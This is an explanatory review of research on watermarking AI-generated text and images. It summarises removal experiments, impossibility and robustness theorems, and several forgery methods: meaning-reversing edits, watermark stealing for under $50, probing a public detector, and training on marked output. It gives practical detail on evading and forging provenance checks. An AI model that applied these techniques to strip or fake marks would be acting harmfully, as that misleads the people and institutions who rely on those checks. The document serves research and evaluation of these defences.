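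For each method, Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens from 15 prompts. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the green-list texts, and Gemma 2 9B wrote the SynthID-Text ones. Qwen then paraphrased every text many times, with different instructions and temperatures. They kept a paraphrase only if its similarity in meaning to the original was at least 0.75, at least 15% of the characters had changed, and it was between half and twice the original's length. This left 846 valid runs.

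| | Green list, one preceding token | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts found before paraphrasing | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Valid paraphrase runs | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Runs that began with a detected text | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| Share of those that lost detection | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly every mark that the detectors had found. But the detectors had missed 70–83% of the marked texts before any editing, so the removal rates come from only the 200 of 846 runs that started with a detected mark. Those 200 runs used only 20 different texts.

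Several paraphrases of one text are not independent evidence, because a faint mark in the original is likely to disappear in all of them. If each text counts only once, the results are still compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 28% of green-list marks surviving (nine detected texts) and up to 45% of Unigram marks (five texts).

Text length explains much of the result. Tamim and Khan used a threshold of z = 4 for both green-list methods. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to reach it. Texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' original test averaged about 80% green tokens, or 40 out of 50. At that strength, only about half of 50-token texts would reach the threshold, although 98.4% of the 200-token texts in the original test did. A threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would have required only 34 green tokens in a 50-token text.

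A text that barely passes can fail after a tiny edit. With 40 green tokens, z is 4.24, but with 39 it is 3.96, below the threshold of 4. Almost any paraphrase will change at least that much. An 800-token text with the same share of green tokens would start at about z = 17. If each seed comes from one preceding token, z should still reach 4 after about half the tokens are replaced at random. The 100% removal rate is therefore weak evidence about long answers.

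The SynthID-Text detector did not classify texts scoring within 0.03 of 0.5, and 24 of the 30 watermarked texts fell in that range. A fixed range is poorly suited to texts of different lengths. For a plain average over 30 rounds, the formula given earlier puts the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at 0.530 for 50 tokens but 0.515 for 200, so a detector could report a match at lower scores on longer texts.

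Tamim and Khan also found that moving the SynthID-Text threshold by 10% reversed 93.6% of verdicts. The threshold was 0.5, so this was a shift of 0.05, and the marked texts' scores all lay between 0.487 and 0.558. A shift that large relative to the range of scores would reverse most verdicts even for a detector that separated marked and unmarked texts well.

More worryingly, the SynthID-Text detector falsely flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased human texts, including a standard sentence for typing practice. One likely reason is that the detector used a weighted average, which gives early rounds more influence. The result therefore depends on fewer scores, and chance variation has a larger effect.

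Tamim and Khan acknowledge that they cannot say how Google's production system would perform. Their texts were 50 tokens long, while the European Commission's Code requires no watermark on passages under 200 tokens, and commercial detectors may use better scoring than MarkLLM's. These limits weaken their removal rates more than their legal conclusion. US federal courts consider whether a method has a known error rate and established standards, and Tamim and Khan judge that all three methods fail on both. An expert witness would have trouble stating a single error rate for a method whose misses depend heavily on text length, model and threshold.

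### Other measurements on text

Larger tests also find that editing greatly reduces detection, though it rarely eliminates it. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues that tested ten watermarking methods against twelve kinds of attack. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT lowered the detection rate of all ten methods to below 30%. Under the same attack conditions, the seeded green list's detection rate was 85.8% on the model OPT and 33.4% on LLaMA 3, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

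*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The verifier replays this routing to find where in the text to look for the mark. Paraphrasing changes the tokens and therefore the routing, so it damages the mark and makes it harder for the verifier to locate. After one paraphrase by another model, detection fell to 34.9% on the model OLMoE and 57.0% on DeepSeek. The test flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts paraphrased the same way. The paraphrases largely kept the original meaning, scoring 0.63 against their originals on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

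Some outputs carry almost no watermark even before editing. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared code that models generated with and without SynthID-Text, using the same random seed. Between 25% and 31% of the samples were identical, so no detector could tell them apart. Detection on code stayed barely above chance at every length tested, so a removal rate for such code would mean very little.

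The providers' claims are mostly modest. Google DeepMind says that its technique can be used for as few as three sentences, and that robustness increases with length. The 50-token results suggest that a mark in such a short passage may often go undetected. Anthropic says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" but that replacing every word will. It adds that whether such a text is still AI-generated is debatable. It is harder to argue that the text is no longer AI-generated when another model paraphrases it in seconds, because the ideas and their order still come from Claude.

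Software can strip unusual or invisible characters from text without changing a word. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, expected Anthropic and OpenAI to rely on such "quiet Unicode trickery", but Anthropic says it adds no hidden characters to Claude's text. A mark in the choice of words remains until someone changes the words.

Even so, a market for removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), one project had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub. Many of the tools strip only metadata or hidden characters, and one developer admitted that his could not yet remove the mark in Claude's word choices. Nobody outside Anthropic could verify the sellers' claims at the time, because the company had not released a detector. Restricting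 access to the detector makes it harder for attackers to check whether they have succeeded, but it also prevents independent researchers from measuring the mark's robustness unless the provider grants them access.

### Edits to images

Image watermarks survive everyday handling much better. Google DeepMind (2023) claimed that SynthID's mark remains detectable after filters and changes in colour and brightness, and Rijo adds cropping, compression and screenshots. Google's own test detected 99.98% of marked images, but it covered only the kinds of edit that Google chose.

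News reports cannot provide a second estimate of how well marks survive editing, because fact-checkers only learn about the marks that survive, such as the one The Next Web described in the fake picture of Senator McConnell.

Regeneration is a harder test than compression because a second model redraws the picture and replaces the fine detail with its own. If only a tenth of the fixed pixel pattern's strength remains, the expected score falls from about ten standard deviations above chance to about one, which is too low to distinguish the picture from an unmarked one. A mark in broader shapes and gradients may last longer, because the second model has to preserve more of those for the picture to look the same.

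A removal rate also needs a measure of damage, since anyone can remove a watermark by painting the picture black. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change per pixel)

Changing every pixel by one step out of 255 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 48 decibels, and changing each by eight steps gives 30. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, but not always a better picture. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel can lower its PSNR sharply, although nobody would notice. When a second model regenerates a portrait, the result can look flawless but have a low PSNR because every hair is different. Human raters would judge the portrait's quality more fairly, and they could also say whether the face still looks like the same person.

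### The disputed attack on SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark. He said he could strip the mark from generated pictures and insert it into others. Google said the claim was untrue. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* answers, "Kind of, but not really." The developer admitted that he had only confused the decoder.

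His admission weakens the claim of reverse engineering, but it doesn't show that the mark is safe. Someone who had fully worked out the encoder could mark any picture. Confusing the decoder is a smaller achievement, but it is enough to pass off a fake as real if the decoder stops reporting a match and the picture still looks good. Google could therefore be right that nobody has reverse-engineered the system, even if some marked pictures escape detection.

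Google's 99.98% figure does not settle the matter either, because it covers ordinary edits, not edits designed to defeat the decoder. A convincing test would apply the developer's method to marked pictures he had not used to develop it. It would report the share the detector missed at a fixed false-positive rate, along with human ratings of the edited pictures.

Anyone running such a test would also have to state which version of the detector they used. Google updated its detector in October, after Full Fact reported that it was flagging apparently real photographs, so a removal rate from April may no longer apply. If the update raised the threshold for a match, the detector will also miss more pictures in which editing has weakened the mark.

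## Can any watermark resist every edit?

A removal test shows at most that one edit defeats one watermark, so a better design might survive. Two research groups have tried to prove that no watermark can resist every edit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, base their argument on the similarity of human and machine writing. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that a long series of small changes can erase any watermark. Other researchers have proved that certain watermarks survive a limited number of edits. These results are compatible because they concern different sets of edits.

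### The total-variation bound

Suppose that human writing has probability H(s) of producing the text s, and a model has probability M(s). The total variation, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It equals

TV = ½ · Σₛ |M(s) − H(s)|

If only three texts were possible, and humans wrote them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% while the model wrote them with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, TV would be ½ · (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A TV of 0 means the two sources produce every text with the same probability, and a TV of 1 means they have no text in common.

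The texts that a detector flags form a set, so the definition limits how well the detector can do:

share of model texts found ≤ false-positive rate + TV

The AUROC, here the chance that a random model text outscores a random human one, equals the area under the curve that plots the share found against the false-positive rate x. Since the share found can't exceed 1, the area is at most

∫₀^(1−TV) (x + TV) dx + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

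For TV = 0.2 this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most model texts found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Some pairs of distributions reach the bound, but others fall short. The best detector for the three-text example has an AUROC of only 0.63. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that if half the texts come from each source, the lowest possible error rate is ½ · (1 − TV). With a TV of 0.2, even the best detector would be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

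The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on artificial three-token texts, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the data. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. Estimating the probability of every possible text was impractical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The larger models were again closer to the human text.

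The GPT-2 result is weak evidence about current chatbots. Merging thousands of words into five groups hides most differences, so the result is only a lower bound on the true TV. Chat training may also push a model away from human writing. Sun and colleagues' classifier could reliably distinguish a base model from its instruction-trained version, which suggests that a model can become more useful without writing more like a person.

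### Longer texts and more samples

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but replies that TV depends on how much text the verifier has. Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of human posts and 70% of a model's posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV for a single post is 0.2. In 100 independent posts, a human will use the phrase about 50 times and the model about 70 times, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A detector that flags accounts with more than 60 uses will be wrong about 2% of the time in each direction, so TV for 100 posts is about 0.96.

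If the sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If the TV for a single sample is δ, the number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number needed.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the passages' scores were independent and normally distributed, a second passage should raise it only to about 0.81, so training on pairs probably also contributed. In other tests, existing detectors improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts became longer.

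Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples, which increases the number required. *Who Wrote This?* adds that a longer text may contain more evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the error rate falls to zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares the teacher's problem to verifying authorship without earlier samples of the author's work. The theorem is therefore much more useful to a platform judging an account with hundreds of posts than to a teacher with one essay.

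### What a secret key changes

A watermark detector compares human text with the model's output under one particular key, not with the ordinary output discussed so far. Human text and the keyed output can differ greatly even if the model ordinarily writes exactly like a human.

If the green list covers half the vocabulary, 200-token human texts will contain about 100 green tokens, and marked texts of that length about 160 if the watermark is as strong as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test. Nearly all marked texts will have more than 130 green tokens, but only about one human text in 100,000 will. The total variation distance (TV) between marked and human texts is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows almost perfect detection. With a distortion-free watermark, only someone with the key can see this difference in a single text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV can be high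 for a watermarked model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also argued that even an unmarked model has a TV near 1, because software computes its "random" numbers from a short seed and can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all texts. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector could exploit this without knowing the seed, and proved that the bound still holds for efficient detectors, apart from a negligible correction. Their reply works for unmarked text, but a provider that adds a watermark keeps the key and can use it for detection.

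The bound becomes relevant to watermarks again after paraphrasing. For a marked passage s, Sadasivan and colleagues compare a paraphrasing model's rewordings with human ones and show that

share of model rewordings flagged ≤ share of human rewordings flagged + TV between the rewordings

If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of the human rewordings, it can flag at most 21% of the model's. So when a paraphraser writes like a person, the detector must either miss many of its texts or flag more of the human ones. Flagging a human rewording isn't always a mistake, because if the original passage came from the watermarked model, a match correctly shows that the model was involved. The result limits how well a detector can tell who did the rewording, but it doesn't rule out a watermark that survives rewording by both people and models.

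### The random-walk theorem

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes. Their theorem concerns strong watermarks and builds on the observation that an attacker need not preserve an answer's meaning. For example, a student who wants to hand in a chatbot's essay only needs an unwatermarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points.

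The theorem has four premises:

1. For any fixed answer, the chance that a detector with a random key flags it is at most ε_pos.
2. The attacker can find out the quality Q(x, y) of any answer y to the prompt x.
3. The attacker can make random changes to an answer, and at least a share ε_pert of these keep its quality at least as high.
4. Changes that keep quality high can lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other, and the sequence doesn't fall into a fixed cycle.

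In the proof, an attacker repeatedly changes the watermarked answer, keeping only the changes that maintain its quality. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps (the mixing time), the probability of being at any particular answer hardly depends on where the walk began. That probability depends on the quality scores and the kind of changes made, neither of which involves the key. The final answer is therefore almost independent of the key, so by the first premise the detector flags it with probability at most about ε_pos.

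If t_max is the longest mixing time for any prompt, the attacker needs to try on the order of t_max / ε_pert changes, including those it discards. The chance of success is about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate, so a 10% rate gives a 45% chance. The chance is halved because the simplest version of the theorem covers only starting answers of at least median quality. If the fourth premise holds for nearly all marked answers, the chance approaches 1 − ε_pos. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector, or knowledge of which watermark the provider uses.

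Suppose a watermarked text has 200 positions, each with one green and one red word that fit equally well, and 160 of the words used are green. Its z-score is 8.5. At each step, an attacker picks a position at random and then randomly picks one of its two words. After t steps, a fraction of about e^(−t/200) of the positions is untouched, and only those still carry the mark. The expected z-score falls to 3.1 after 200 steps and 0.4 after 600. If half the attempted changes damaged the text and had to be discarded, the attacker would need about 1,200 attempts to complete 600 steps.

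### The original experiments

In the text experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the open model Llama 2 7B continue news articles for 200 tokens. A smaller model, T5, then repeatedly replaced short stretches of the text, and a model trained on human preferences judged the quality. GPT-3.5 could check for remaining errors. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the seeded green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed list Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme that Stanford CRFM published.

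All three averages are below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but the two for green lists are close enough to it that some individual texts probably still exceeded it. Very few green-list texts would have exceeded the stricter threshold of z = 4. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average was between −0.07 and −0.09, close to no preference. But this score counted only strong preferences, and only for texts on which the attack had succeeded, so it could miss many small losses of quality.

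T5 could not have written the articles itself. GPT-4 rated the watermarked Llama text much better than T5's attempts in all 40 comparisons. The attack therefore used a much weaker writer than the watermarked model. But one of its judges, GPT-3.5, was not weaker and could have written a news article from scratch.

The image version of the attack redrew small squares of a picture until the attacker had accepted 100 changes. It raised the average p-value from about 0.00001 to 0.06 for one watermark and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for another, and slightly reduced image quality. The model that redrew the squares was only a little weaker than the models that generated the pictures, so this is weaker evidence that an attacker can succeed with a weak model.

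### Can an attacker judge quality?

Zhang and colleagues expect judging an answer to be no harder than writing one. The watermarked model itself could be the judge, since grading an answer doesn't add a watermark to it.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested this premise. They changed answers to 100 prompts up to 20 times in succession, and people judged whether the changed versions were at least as good as the originals. Llama 3.1 70B, which had written the answers, predicted these judgments with an F1 score of 67–71%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached 77.4%.

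A judge's mistakes accumulate. If 5% of the changes it accepts do slight damage, a text will contain about five such flaws after 100 accepted changes. But the judges in this test were models from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that better models would make better judges. The 77.4% result makes the premise doubtful for the models tested, but it may hold for later ones.

Computer code is different because a single wrong character can break a program. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a perfect quality judge for code can't exist, since it would have to solve problems related to the halting problem. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This undermines the theorem's premise for code in general, but an attacker can make only changes known to be safe, such as renaming a variable. The paper also shows that rewriting code without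 changing its function breaks watermarks based on short token sequences.

If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker can't change anything, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider can't add a watermark either. Text that leaves little room for variation therefore tends to be both hard to alter with the walk and weakly watermarked.

### Does the walk forget where it started?

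To test mixing, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated two answers to the same prompt, applied a long series of changes to one of them, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the text had been fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document, Llama identified the origin 98.8% of the time. Stronger models identified the origin in all the remaining cases.

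This is good evidence that the walks did not mix, but a walk can remove a watermark long before it mixes. An article about a flood may keep its place names, quotations and order of points after its word choices no longer have any connection to the key. The attack that reworded single sentences removed the green-list mark from 56.5% of texts, even though the tests could still trace every text to its origin.

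The attacks removed the watermark from an average of 26.1% of texts across three watermarks and seven kinds of change. The estimate fell to 10.5% after people checked a sample of these texts for lost quality. An attacker would not choose a method at random, though, and taking the best of the seven for each watermark gives an average of about 30%. These estimates are rough because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, but they show that the attack was much less dependable in practice than the theorem suggests.

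Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the good answers are all connected by small changes. A story like *Star Wars* and one like *The Lord of the Rings* may both be excellent, but the stories halfway between them are likely to be muddled. If the judge rejects muddled stories, small changes can never lead from one to the other. The good answers would then form separate groups, and the theorem would not apply.

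This may not help the provider much if the mark is in the wording, because one island can contain countless wordings of the same story. It matters more if the mark is in the meaning. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes such a watermark, which is likely to survive any edit that preserves a numerical representation of the text's meaning. An attacker then has to change what the text says. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their argument, but the attacker has to find a path of small changes from one good essay to a substantially different one.

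### Removing a mark or writing afresh

The attack is only worthwhile if it takes less effort than producing an unmarked text another way. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, one rewrite of a whole document took 213 seconds, so 100 in a row would take almost six hours. An open model without a watermark could write a new essay in far less time.

The walk is therefore most useful when the watermarked model writes much better than any model the attacker can run, but the attacker can still recognise good answers. Without a good judge, the text deteriorates during the walk. An attacker who has an equally good model without a watermark doesn't need the walk. If the attacker's model is weaker but can paraphrase well, paraphrasing is easier than the walk, because it can replace most of the words in one pass while keeping the better text's argument. Paraphrasing lacks the theorem's guarantee of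 success, but Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced detection of one green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%.

### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

Zhang and colleagues explicitly set aside weak watermarks, for which researchers have proved positive results. Researchers usually measure changes to a text by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Some theorems cover only replacements, which is a serious restriction, because inserting one word at the start shifts every later word by one position.

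Stanford CRFM proved that its watermark survives the replacement of a constant fraction of tokens, however long the text is. If the edits also include insertions and deletions, the fraction it provably survives shrinks slowly as the text gets longer. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes also tolerate a constant fraction of replacements, but their guarantee for deletions holds only if the deletions are random, and it relies on an unrealistic assumption about how language models choose words.

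*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) removed these restrictions. Its watermark is undetectable without the key and survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and replacements, even if an attacker chooses them. It survives these edits because each symbol stands for a position in a hidden codeword. In a simplified version, the provider encodes the codeword 0110 as the symbols 2 and 3, the positions of its ones. If someone deletes the 2, the 3 still refers to the third position, whereas in an ordinary encoding the deletion would shift everything after it.

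The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption. It also requires that the model have enough choice on average and that the vocabulary grow with the level of security. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement, but the share of edits it tolerates is proportional to α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α reflects how much choice the model has. Even for α = 0.1, which requires nearly random text, α⁷ is one in ten million. Detection time grows as a power of the security level, with an exponent proportional to 1/α⁴, which is 10,000 for α = 0.1. The result proves that such a watermark can exist, but it is unusable with these parameters.

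The choices that carry the watermark also have to be spread through the text. If a page of predictable code contains one freely worded comment, an attacker can erase the watermark by rewriting only the comment. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore guarantees robustness to a constant fraction of arbitrary edits only when there is sufficient entropy across a constant fraction of the output. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) combines robustness to replacements with protection against forgery.

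### The highest share of changes

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved where such guarantees must end for watermarks that hide a codeword. If each symbol has q possible values, no scheme can reliably survive independent changes to more than a share

1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half.

The limit is half the bits because an attacker who replaces every bit with a coin flip changes about half of them and leaves no information about the codeword. A detector that still reported a match would also have to report one for random strings, so its false-positive rate would be very high. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that survive changes to any smaller share of the bits, so the threshold is exact for independent changes.

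An edit that people barely notice can reach this limit. Gunn and colleagues' image watermark hides its codeword in the signs of the starting noise. Francati and colleagues cropped marked pictures slightly and enlarged them again. The pictures still looked intact, but about half of the recovered signs had flipped, and the decoder consistently failed to recover the codeword. A theorem that allows for many wrong bits therefore may not protect a picture from an ordinary crop, because its limit applies to changes in the hidden code, not to changes a viewer would notice.

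### Why both kinds of theorem are true

The positive theorems cover texts close to a marked one, but the random walk has no limit on how far it can go. In the example with 200 pairs of words, a guarantee against changing 5% of the tokens covers ten words. About half of the steps change a word, so the walk leaves the protected region after a little more than 20 steps. After 600 steps, about 95 of the 200 words differ from the original, close to the limit of one half for a binary code. No theorem guarantees that the mark survives the whole walk, even though each step is a tiny edit.

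The provider can't solve this by enlarging the protected region until it contains every good answer, because the detector would then flag good answers written by people. To keep the false-positive rate low, the provider has to leave many good answers unmarked, and the theorem's fourth premise is that the attacker can reach them.

Theorems that guarantee robustness usually don't cover paraphrasing, because it can change most of the tokens. *CORE-BREW* (2026) presents a watermark designed to withstand only moderate edits, and acknowledges that sufficiently aggressive rewriting can destroy most watermarks embedded in the choice of tokens, including its own. Golowich and Moitra likewise consider robust watermarks most useful against "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as an editor who improves an AI-written news article or a student with an essay due in an hour. The guarantee no longer applies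 if the student has time to run the essay through an unwatermarked paraphrasing model.

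## Forging a watermark without the model's key

A forger might want to add a chatbot's watermark to a racist article that the chatbot would have refused to write. Some news agencies and camera makers also watermark real photographs, and a forger who copies such a watermark can make a fake picture look authentic.

A low false-positive rate offers little protection, because a forger can collect thousands of texts that carry the key's pattern.

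### Unforgeability as a game

Lin and colleagues use "soundness" for the ordinary guarantee that the detector has only a negligible probability of accepting a text written independently of the key. They define unforgeability, a stronger guarantee, through a game between the provider and a forger.

1. The provider draws a secret key.
2. The forger sends the model any prompts and collects the marked answers y₁, …, yₙ. The forger can also submit any text to the detector and see the verdict.
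3. The forger produces a text ζ.
4. The forger wins if the detector accepts ζ and ζ is far from every yᵢ.

A watermark is unforgeable if no efficient forger has more than a negligible chance of producing text that is detected as watermarked and is far from every genuine answer the forger has seen. "Far" needs a definition, such as a minimum number of changed tokens. Without the distance requirement, deleting a comma from a genuine answer would count as a forgery, and no robust watermark could be unforgeable.

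In *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), the forger instead wins by producing any watermarked text that the provider's model would refuse to write, even if it closely resembles a genuine answer. Someone who turns a harmless answer into a harmful one by changing two words can therefore win this game but not the previous one.

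Neither game covers misleading uses of genuine outputs. If a user asks a model for a short story in the form of a news report and then posts it as news, the watermark is real and the detector correctly detects it, but only the prompt would show that the text was requested as fiction.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

The earlier 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.24. Someone changes "the drug is safe" in that text to "the drug is not safe". If each green list depends on the preceding token, this adds the token "not" and can change the colour of only one other token, "safe". In the worst case, "not" is red and "safe" changes from green to red. The text then has 129 green tokens out of 201 and a z-score of 4.02, which is still above the threshold of 4.

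A forger can change what a watermarked text means without removing the watermark, because the watermark is designed to survive edits. A detector that tolerates ten edits must accept every text within ten edits of a watermarked one, including texts with the opposite meaning. The sum of the token scores does not show which word the forger changed.

In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed how easy such edits are. They changed a watermarked biography of Alan Turing to say that he was born in 1950 instead of 1912, was American, and contributed to musicology. The watermark detector's z-score stayed at 5.98. The attack needs only one answer from the watermarked model and no knowledge of the key.

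Pang and colleagues also had GPT-4 falsify answers from Llama 2 7B by changing fewer than three words in a sentence. About 94% of the edited texts still had a z-score above 4. When they read 100 of the edited texts, 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original.

Inserting words weakens a watermark less than replacing them, because the original words stay in the text. With a fixed green list, 40 random insertions into a 200-token text multiply the expected z-score by √(200/240), or 0.91, while 40 random replacements multiply it by 0.8. In tests of three watermarks, Pang and colleagues could insert offensive words amounting to more than 20% of the median text's length before detection failed. They conclude that a robust watermark alone is not suitable proof that content is authentic.

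A forger who relies on small edits needs a genuine answer from the model that is already close to the desired text. To put the watermark on arbitrary text, the forger needs some knowledge of its pattern.

### Learning the pattern from answers

A green-list watermark makes some words unusually common after certain other words. Anyone who collects enough marked text can estimate which words the watermark favors, and then steer an unmarked model towards them. Researchers call this watermark stealing. According to Pang and colleagues, one early version of the attack needed a million queries to the watermarked model.

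Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, made the attack much cheaper. For less than $50 in queries, they could forge several leading green-list watermarks, including a variant that other researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate of over 80%. The forger had to know the watermark's design but did not need the key or the detector.

The standard experiment used 30,000 answers of 800 tokens, or 24 million tokens, so $50 works out to about $2 per million tokens. Even at ten times that price, a forger would pay less than $500 once and could then mark any number of texts.

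How much text the forger needs depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine each seed. When one token determines it, the same seeds recur constantly, but most combinations of four tokens are rare, so the forger has little evidence about which words each combination favours.

### SynthID-Text is harder to forge

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tried the same attack on SynthID-Text and added its components one at a time. They counted a forgery as successful if GPT-4 rated its quality highly and the detector accepted it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

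| Watermark | Queries | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, three preceding tokens | 30,000 | 82% |
| Green list, four preceding tokens | 30,000 | 15% |
| The same with a tournament | 30,000 | 9% |
| Full SynthID-Text | 30,000 | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |
| Full SynthID-Text with the Bayesian detector | 90,000 | 5% |

Most of the protection came from the fourth preceding token. The last component switches the watermark off when a window of tokens recurs, so the text that the forger collects contains less of the pattern. The Bayesian detector helps because its training examples come from the watermarked model, so it also responds to that model's natural traces, which a forger's own model usually lacks.

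The result does not show that SynthID-Text is safe from forgery. Jovanović and colleagues did not adapt their attack to SynthID-Text's tournament sampling, and the attack's success rose almost fourfold when they tripled the number of queries. They ran the watermark on a local copy of Llama 2 7B with the published settings, not on Gemini. They also left open whether a forger would do better by training a model on the watermarked answers.

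The mark is also easier to remove because each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word can spoil five scores. An ordinary paraphrasing model removed the mark from more than 90% of texts averaging about 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% and 26% for two green-list schemes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, tested a less informed forger, who did not know how the watermark used the preceding tokens. Their method estimates the pattern under several assumptions and chooses among these estimates at every word. The forger had 10,000 watermarked texts and no access to the detector. The table shows the share of forged 200-token texts that the detector accepted as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 1%, across two watermarked models and two sets of prompts.

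| Watermark | 2024 method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 2–4% | 4–13% |
| Unbiased, a scheme that preserves average probabilities | 5–9% | 18–20% |

The rates for green lists are lower than the 2024 rate of 80% partly because the forger had a third as many texts and wrote shorter forgeries. The adaptive method matched the older one with 2,000 texts instead of 10,000, but it noticeably lowered the quality of the writing. For SynthID-Text, about seven in eight forgeries failed even in the best result.

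An attacker who has read a watermark's published description can choose the attack that suits it. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who removes watermarks that are hard to learn and forges those that survive rewording. Every existing watermark in the paper's comparison failed against this attacker. The watermark the paper proposes computes its seeds from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It still loses about half its signal, compared with two thirds for the best alternative.

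### What a public detector gives away

Access to a detector makes forging easier, though none of these forgers needed it. Pang and colleagues considered a public detection service that returns a z-score or p-value. A forger can use those scores to find which wordings the key favours. The number of queries required grows only in proportion to the text's length, and the forger doesn't need a large collection of watermarked answers.

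One proposed defense is to add random noise to the reported score. The service computes the noise from the text itself, so a repeated query returns the same number. If the noise were fresh for every query, a forger could submit the same text many times and average the results to remove it. The noise also makes results less precise for honest users, especially for texts near the threshold.

The European Commission's Code allows providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts. This slows forgers down, but attacks that use only a model's answers still work.

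### Models that inherit the mark

A model trained on watermarked text can start to produce the watermark itself. It learns to predict the next word, and in watermarked text the key influences that word. Researchers call this radioactivity. It occurs even if the developer training the new model doesn't know the text is watermarked.

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, used the effect to forge watermarks. They trained a small open model on about 10,000 answers from a watermarked one, estimated how the watermark had changed the small model's word probabilities, and then applied a stronger version of that change to an unmarked copy. The forger needs only finished answers, not knowledge of which watermark the provider uses.

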